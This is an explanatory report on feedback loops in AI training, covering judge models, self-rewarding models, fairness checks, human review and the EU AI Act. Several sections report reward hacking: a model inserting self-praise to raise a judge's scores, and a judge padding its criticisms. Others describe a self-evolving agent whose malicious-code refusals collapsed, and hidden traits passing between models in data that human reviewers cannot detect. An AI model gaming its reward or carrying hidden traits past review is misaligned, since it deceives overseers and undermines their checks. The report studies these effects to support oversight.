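The proposed remedy, in the last two rows, lets several parties judge the synthetic data without exchanging their real records. They build stand-in datasets that lie mathematically between their own data and a shared starting point. One version averages these datasets into a single reference, while the other keeps a separate reference for each party and gives diminishing credit for pictures that serve a party already well covered. Separate references worked best, but the parties must recalculate them whenever the generator produces new candidates.

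Part of the improvement probably comes simply from using ten parties' data. Qiao and colleagues warn that if most of the parties are biased, the filter will enforce their shared bias. The filter would also have no reference for a group missing from every party's records.

### Models as judges

A judge model scores outputs or picks the better of two, usually by following written instructions. Its judgments also reflect its training, which often includes human preferences. On a narrow question, these judgments can agree well with those of people. Shao and colleagues compared a model's judgments with human ones on whether agents had used self-made tools unsafely. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for one agent and 0.82 for another, based on 25 cases for each.

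Agreement between an automated judge and human reviewers is harder to maintain when a model trains on the judge's scores, because the model can learn to raise those scores without doing the task better. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict how software would respond to an agent's actions. It began inserting praise for itself into its predictions, which can raise the judge's score. The researchers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence.

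Training a judge to match human reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a judge for making the same criticisms as people. It learned to produce far too many criticisms, since some were bound to match. The researchers switched to a score that also penalised irrelevant criticisms, but after long training the judge began repeating the same ones. Reward hacking can also happen without retraining. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that a model with fixed weights can adapt to a judge's feedback within a conversation.

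An automated selection step can also make an agent more dangerous. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent revise its own workflow for 20 rounds, and it ended up writing three solutions and having a model choose among them. Its refusal rate for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one case the model rejected a harmless simulation and chose code that communicated with an attacker's server, apparently because it was more detailed.

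### Self-critique against written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to reduce its reliance on people to label harmful answers. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then chooses which of two answers better follows the principles, and these choices guide further training. People write the principles, and in the original work they also judged which answers were helpful.

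Anthropic still uses a version of this approach. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training examples and rank possible answers.

The outside information here is the text of the principles. The principles help only while the model interprets them properly, and retraining can change what a model treats as "harmful".

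### Models that reward their own outputs

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both writer and judge, starting with Meta's Llama 2 70B. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three separate scores out of five. Training then made it more likely to produce answers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to produce answers like the lowest-scoring one.

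People shaped this loop before it started. The model first trained on 3,200 highly rated, human-written examples, all in English, and on 1,630 grading examples, which the researchers kept only if their rankings of answers matched people's. The researchers also wrote the scoring guide, which rewards relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It gives no points for fairness, and a justified refusal could lose points for not answering the question.

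The third model beat the second in 47.7% of comparisons and lost 12.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge. It won 20.4% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, up from 9.9% for the first model. But the third model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better, and they expect the gains to level off.

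*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such gains. Early rounds reward the model's most confident answers, which stabilises the model and makes later learning more reliable. These rounds do not bring the model closer to any outside preference, so they provide no signal to correct a confident error about a social group.

Later researchers got self-reward to work for mathematics for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-weight model answer each problem 32 times, treated its most common answer as correct and rewarded every response that agreed. On two training sets, the model matched the best results of one trained with the true answers. On a third, with 17,398 problems, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer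 to almost every problem. Its reward had risen sharply because the method rewarded matching answers, even when they were wrong.

The researchers could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they needed some problems with known answers to choose the right moment. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer eventually makes a model always give the answer it initially favoured, whether or not it is right. On a political question where a model expresses one view 60% of the time and another 40%, the same reward would eliminate the second view.

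### Why are code and mathematics easier to check than fairness?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A program can also run code against tests even if it can't write that code. Shafayat and colleagues call this difference the generation–verification gap. Because these checks don't depend on a model's judgment of the answer, persuasive wording can't change the result.

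Even a reliable check protects only what it measures. In Absolute Zero, the program checked the code correctly while the model's refusals weakened.

People may agree on all the facts and still disagree about which standard of fairness to apply. Suppose a set of past loan decisions approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A model that reproduces every decision makes no errors by that record, but its approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men. If it approves 50 of each, the rates match, but it rejects ten men whom the record approved and approves ten women whom the record rejected. A program can calculate both the approval gap and the errors, but somebody still has to decide whether the past decisions should count as correct.

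Once people agree on a rule, such as not letting the name on a job application affect its assessment, a program can test whether a model follows it. But that test can't show whether the assessment is good.

### Training on a chosen mix of groups

Wyllie and colleagues tried to counteract the loss of groups in their loops by rebalancing each training batch. Their algorithm, STAR, sorts examples by social group and label, such as men and women rated "attractive" or not, and is designed to fill an equal quota for each combination.

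For a batch of 100, STAR usually draws 125 candidates and uses classifiers to label them. If there are four combinations of labels, each has a quota of 25. A combination that makes up 8% of the model's outputs will supply only about ten of the candidates. All ten enter the batch, and randomly chosen leftover candidates, mostly from more common combinations, fill the other 15 places. The combination's share rises from 8% to about 10%, well short of 25%. A combination that has disappeared from the outputs stays at zero.

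When the researchers recycled only the labels on coloured digits, STAR improved accuracy and made favourable predictions more equal between groups. In the loop that trained generators on celebrity photographs, applying STAR to the generators preserved more of the minority group, though not an equal share. Applying it only to the classifiers did not consistently help in fully synthetic loops, because the generators supplying their data were still collapsing.

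The correction had drawbacks. Balancing the generators' batches gave lower accuracy on the coloured digits and the celebrity photographs than balancing only the classifiers' batches. It can also reuse scarce examples more often, exposing them to more labelling mistakes and more rounds of recycling. On the digits, the gap in error rates began to grow after the 15th generation even as favourable predictions became more equal, the same conflict as in the loan example. On FairFace, STAR could not fill its quotas for the racial groups that the generator rarely produced, and large disparities remained.

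Wyllie and colleagues chose equal quotas for their simulations but warn that no target mix is neutral or objectively best. STAR would work just as well with a target of 85% women among nurses as with 50%, so the developer has to choose the target and decide which groups to count.

### How much can fixes for self-evolving agents recover?

Extra safety training and a reminder that memories are only for reference each reversed part of the losses in self-evolving agents. Shao and colleagues also tried the reminder on agents that had learned from users' ratings, and added a safety instruction to the workflow's selection step. The table shows how much of each loss the remedies reversed.

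| What had changed | Measure | Before | After evolution | With remedy | Loss reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory of coding strategies | Refusals of malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory of users' ratings | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

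The 72% figure looks best partly because the original loss was small. It is also the least certain, since it is based on a gain of only 13 requests. All three changes to instructions left most of the loss in place.

A warning helped much more when agents had to judge outside software. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. An agent based on Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of the 371 malicious samples without a warning, and 69.0% when told to check whether the project was safe and refuse if it wasn't. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. Both agents still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples, and these rates don't measure how many harmless projects the agents would also reject.

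Agents also need checks on the tools they make. In tests of eight models, agents created an unsafe tool or used a safe one carelessly in an average of 65.5% of cases. One agent made a tool to remove personal details from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that can help identify patients. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for security flaws and having a judge model check it again whenever an agent uses it for a new purpose, but they did not test this.

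These remedies also depended on people. The extra safety training used an outside dataset and human supervision. The researchers could add a warning to the workflow's selection step only after discovering that it was choosing dangerous code. They note that an evolving workflow's structure is hard to predict, so developers may not know where a check is needed until something has gone wrong.

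## Where do people enter the loop, and what does their review achieve?

People can act at many points in a loop, from choosing the first training data to writing the rules for automated checks to shutting the loop down. Their review helps most when it adds something the model lacks, such as unfamiliar material or a count of how often each group appears in the outputs. If reviewers only pick the outputs they like best, the outputs can become less varied.

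### Six points of entry

Suppose a company runs an image generator and retrains it several times a year on a mixture of photographs and pictures that its users liked.

Staff begin by choosing the photographs. If the collection has too few male nurses compared with the company's chosen reference, staff can add some before training starts. This corrects a skew that exists before any feedback, but it can't catch changes that the loop causes later unless staff choose new photographs for every generation.

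Users then write prompts, and staff write the principles that automated judges apply. A prompt that states a nurse's gender stops the model from using its default. But users also learn from the model which prompts work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, collected 107,051 series of prompts from Midjourney users, each series aimed at a single picture. In the longest series, the prompts gradually became longer, more repetitive and easier for a language model to predict. Some users were adding details they had left out, but there was also initial evidence that users were adapting to the wording the model handled best. A new model trained on such prompts would learn the wording that suited the earlier model along with what people wanted.

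Next, users select pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how their choices can feed a loop. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A user will reject a picture of a nurse with six fingers, but can't tell from four pictures whether 95% of the nurses generated the day before were women.

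The company then pays people to label the selected pictures, for example as showing a nurse or a doctor. Fresh human labels keep a model from learning its predecessor's mistakes as facts. Models did learn such mistakes in the chains of classifiers that Wyllie and colleagues built. In a chatbot's loop, labellers can also mark harmful answers that the model should have refused to give.

Before releasing the new model, auditors give it the same test as the old one. This is the only step that measures drift directly.

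If the audit finds a problem, staff can stop the training or go back to a saved model. Going back restores the old behaviour, but the unwanted pictures may still be in the dataset or on the web, so the next round of training could repeat the drift.

| Where people act | What they can catch or correct | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Skew that exists before the loop starts | Changes that the loop causes later |
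| Prompts and principles | Gaps the model would fill by habit, and known kinds of harm | Traits and harms that nobody thought to mention |
| Selecting outputs | Visible faults in single outputs | Shifts across thousands of outputs |
| Labelling | Mistakes and harmful content that would pass to the next model | Groups and problems that have no label |
| Audits between generations | Changes in group shares, refusals or consistency | Anything outside the test |
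| Stopping or rolling back | Drift that an audit has already found | Outputs already in circulation |

### How picking favourites narrows the outputs

Suppose a model draws equally often in two styles, A and B. Each user sees two pictures and picks one, and when the styles differ, A wins 60% of the time. Only the chosen pictures enter the next training set, and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly. If B has a share $q$ in one round, its share in the next is

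$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\times 0.4$$

The $q^2$ term is the chance that both pictures are in style B, so B wins whatever the user prefers. The rest is the chance of a mixed pair, multiplied by B's 40% chance of winning it. B's share falls from 50% to 45% after one round, to about 26% after five and to 11% after ten, even though B is only slightly less popular than the other style.

Ferbach and colleagues analyse the general case. They give each output $x$ a score $r(x)$ for how much people like it. A user who sees $K$ outputs picks output $x_k$ with probability

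$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

In the two-style example, $K$ is 2 and $e^{r}$ is 1.5 times as large for A as for B. With the same preference, B's share falls faster if users choose from more pictures, because they then more often compare a picture in style B with several in style A. The table shows B's share.

| Round | Choosing from 2 | Choosing from 4 | Choosing from very many |
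|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| 5 | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| 10 | 11% | 4% | 2% |

If the loop trains only on chosen outputs, Ferbach and colleagues prove that average popularity keeps rising:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest score that any of the first model's outputs can reach, and the variance measures how much popularity differs between outputs. The rise stops only when the variance reaches zero, when all the remaining outputs are equally popular. Outputs even slightly less popular than the top ones eventually disappear. Those that tie for first place survive in their original proportions, so the loop can end with more than one picture.

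Sampling at a low temperature always favours the group that is already most common, but selection can make a rare style more common if people prefer it. Reviewers could therefore use selection to restore a group that the model underrepresents, but they would have to consider the group's share and not just pick the best picture.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model made 50,000 pictures and a program kept 2,500 of them for training. When the program favoured pictures that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. In another run, the program favoured pictures that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed. The classes still became more unequal, presumably because some are easier to recognise than others, so a preference for clear pictures can also change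 what the pictures show. These runs demonstrate the mechanism, but they don't measure the strength of human taste, because a program made the choices instead of people.

Real data slows the narrowing. When real pictures made up two thirds of each training set, the ten classes stayed roughly equal under the same confidence filter. The mathematical guarantee has a stricter condition, that chosen outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, or less than a quarter when users choose from four. In the two-style example, if the human-made data is evenly split between the styles, B settles at about 45% when that data is half of the training set and about 21% when it is a tenth.

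The effect of review also depends on the reviewers' motives. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies what happens when some people deliberately choose outputs that push a model in the wrong direction. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

### Do human owners keep their agents varied?

On Moltbook, an agent's owner can change its instructions and reading material at any time, not just choose between finished outputs. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied whether this involvement keeps the agents' posts from becoming repetitive. They collected about 13.5 million posts and comments from late January to mid-June 2026 and analysed 30,076 agents that were active on a regular schedule.

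The researchers turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the average distance between an agent's posts in the same week. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, an agent's posts were on average 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user's posts. Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart.

An agent's posts also became more alike during its first four weeks, with the distance between them falling on average by about 0.013 a week. Reddit users showed no such decline. Agents also became slightly more similar to one another, though this result is less certain. Having a human owner did not prevent the narrowing.

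However, most of the difference between agents and people existed from the start. Three weeks of decline at that rate would account for only about 0.04 of the 0.30 gap. The trend comes from the 2,612 agents that Lai and colleagues could follow for at least four weeks. 65% of them became less varied, but the decline was statistically significant for only 13%.

About one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth both for the variety of its own posts and for how much they differed from other agents' posts. To look for an explanation, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of the more varied agents tended to value originality, supply wide-ranging material and revise that material when the posts became repetitive. One had long conversations with his agent about books and culture. Another widened his agent's focus from affordable food to include finance when it kept responding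 to the same things. A third, whose agent drew on theology and the biology of slugs, advised other owners to "feed it something that is not about AI".

In the survey, owners of more varied agents made changes about as often as other owners, but they made different kinds of changes. 69% of them made changes at least weekly, compared with 61% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their most recent change, 13 of 33 owners of more varied agents had altered the model's settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 1 of 17 other owners. The others were more likely to have edited the agent's stored context or memory.

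This evidence is suggestive at best. The study is observational, so it can't show that the owners' habits caused the variety. Owners who value originality might also choose different language models, and an agent with a narrow task will write less varied posts whatever its owner does. Some owners may have written posts themselves, and Moltbook does not record which posts those are. All 11 interviewees were men, and the survey covered only owners whose agents already differed from their peers more than most agents did. With 53 responses, the survey could also have missed a moderate benefit from frequent changes.

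An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to a loop. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, did this with 879 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They arranged writers in five-by-five grids. One grid contained only people, another only GPT-4o, and a third both. Every grid began with the same short story, in which John can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. For 25 rounds, each writer chose a story from a neighbour, elaborated on it and passed it on.

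The AI-only network produced the most varied stories on average, and the human-only network the least. But variety fell over time in the AI-only network and rose in the mixed one, which ended up the most varied. The people kept John, the cat and the keys in their stories, while GPT-4o dropped them and increasingly wrote about dreams and the cosmos. In the mixed network, people therefore seem to have contributed continuity and the model most of the new ideas.

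Judging from the number of contributions, there was only one network of each kind, so the result could partly reflect how those particular networks happened to develop. Mixing two kinds of writer may also raise variety automatically, because a story by a person and one by GPT-4o usually have few words in common. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger experiment with 1,363 people and 7,865 bots, supports the main finding. It also suggests that the automatic effect of mixing is not the full explanation, because people's own stories became more varied in mixed networks than in human-only ones. Combining different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, brought some of the same benefit, so at least part of it comes from having different kinds of contributor, not specifically from having people.

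Neither experiment retrained a model, and neither they nor the Moltbook study measured which social groups appeared in the text.

### Who reviews, and how carefully?

Reviewers are rarely representative of everyone a model's outputs will affect. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of synthetic images with human ratings. According to its documentation, the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Ferbach and colleagues suspect that the JourneyDB dataset has a similar bias.

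The make-up of the review panel can determine which style survives. In the two-style example, suppose 80% of the reviewers come from a group that picks A in 70% of mixed pairs, and 20% come from a group that picks A in only 20%. Together they pick A 60% of the time, so A's share rises to 89% after ten rounds. With equal numbers from each group, they would pick A only 45% of the time, and its share would fall to 27%. A balanced panel would reverse the drift, but the outputs would still narrow. To prevent that, the reviewers would need a target for the mix of styles.

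Reviewers may also trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose a model suggests a label for each picture, and 10% of its suggestions are wrong. If reviewers accept 70% of the wrong suggestions, 7% of the final labels will be wrong, even though all of them will be recorded as checked by people. The next model trained on these labels then learns the mistakes. One precaution is to have some reviewers label pictures without seeing the model's suggestions.

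Volume also limits what human review can achieve. Reading all 13.5 million posts and comments in the Moltbook study at ten seconds each would take about 37,000 hours. That would occupy 47 people full-time for the whole period, and none of them would read enough to notice a gradual change across the site.

Auditors can estimate how often a common feature appears by reading a random sample of 1,000 outputs, which will usually give a result within about three percentage points. Rare harms are harder to find this way. If one output in 10,000 contains instructions for a weapon, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing every case. Automated judges can search the rest and pass suspicious outputs to people, but then the reviewers see only the kinds of harm that the judges can detect.

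### When reading the outputs reveals nothing

A reviewer could inspect every output and still miss a trait that the next model will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) later tested it on openly available models and confirmed that it can happen, but not with every trait or model.

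Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as the panda, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter kept only answers made up of correctly formatted numbers. A "student", initially a copy of the same model without the instruction, then trained on 10,000 of these answers. The control was another copy trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction.

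When researchers later asked students based on Qwen2.5-7B for their favourite animal, several named their teacher's favourite more often than the control did. The effect was stronger for politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences from the teacher model with the panda preference from control sequences. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sequences must contain some trace of the preference, since a student model can learn it from them, but a person reading them would be very unlikely to find it.

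The effect doesn't always appear. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite, including those trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that traits pass much less strongly between different models than between copies of the same one. Repeatedly retraining one model on its own outputs is therefore more likely to pass on traits than training on text collected from many models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that larger synthetic datasets don't dilute hidden traits and can pass them on more precisely.

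The training method may matter even more. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. In their experiments with open models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The test by van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA, so it can't rule this out. The strongest original results can't either, because they came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Loops that retrain all of a model's weights may be much less vulnerable.

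Testing the new model directly can reveal traits that are hidden in its training data, if auditors ask the right question under the right conditions. One student model that Nief and colleagues trained named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test included the same standard opening instruction as its training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). Without that instruction, it did so in 13% of its answers, close to the original model's 9%, so an auditor who left out the instruction would have found almost no sign of the trait.

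In these experiments, the researchers planted the traits on purpose. The results show that a retraining loop could pass a hidden preference from one generation of models to the next, but not how often such a preference would arise or grow by itself.

### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these forms of review, but only for high-risk AI systems. Three of its provisions directly concern feedback loops.

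Article 10 requires developers to train and test a system on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. For a tool that screens job applicants, then, representativeness is judged against the people likely to apply, not the population of the web. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must then take steps to prevent and reduce those biases.

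Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't require a person to check every output, and being aware of automation bias won't necessarily prevent it.

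Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. A hiring tool that keeps retraining on its own past recommendations is a clear example of such a system. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is less clear whether the phrase covers an agent with fixed weights that adds notes to its memory.

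A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, exam marking or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under the laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. An ordinary chatbot or image generator isn't high-risk just because it produces synthetic data, so the three articles would not cover most of the loops that researchers have studied.

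None of the three articles applies yet. The amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026.

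The amendments keep the main duties but allow exceptions for products. The European Commission may limit how the three articles apply where other product laws protect people at least as well. The articles don't apply directly to vehicles, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I.

Another change could make audits easier. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups equally, auditors often need to know people's ethnicity, which European privacy law protects strictly. The European Union already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The article mentions cases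 where outputs influence later inputs, but it doesn't oblige these developers and organisations to look for bias.
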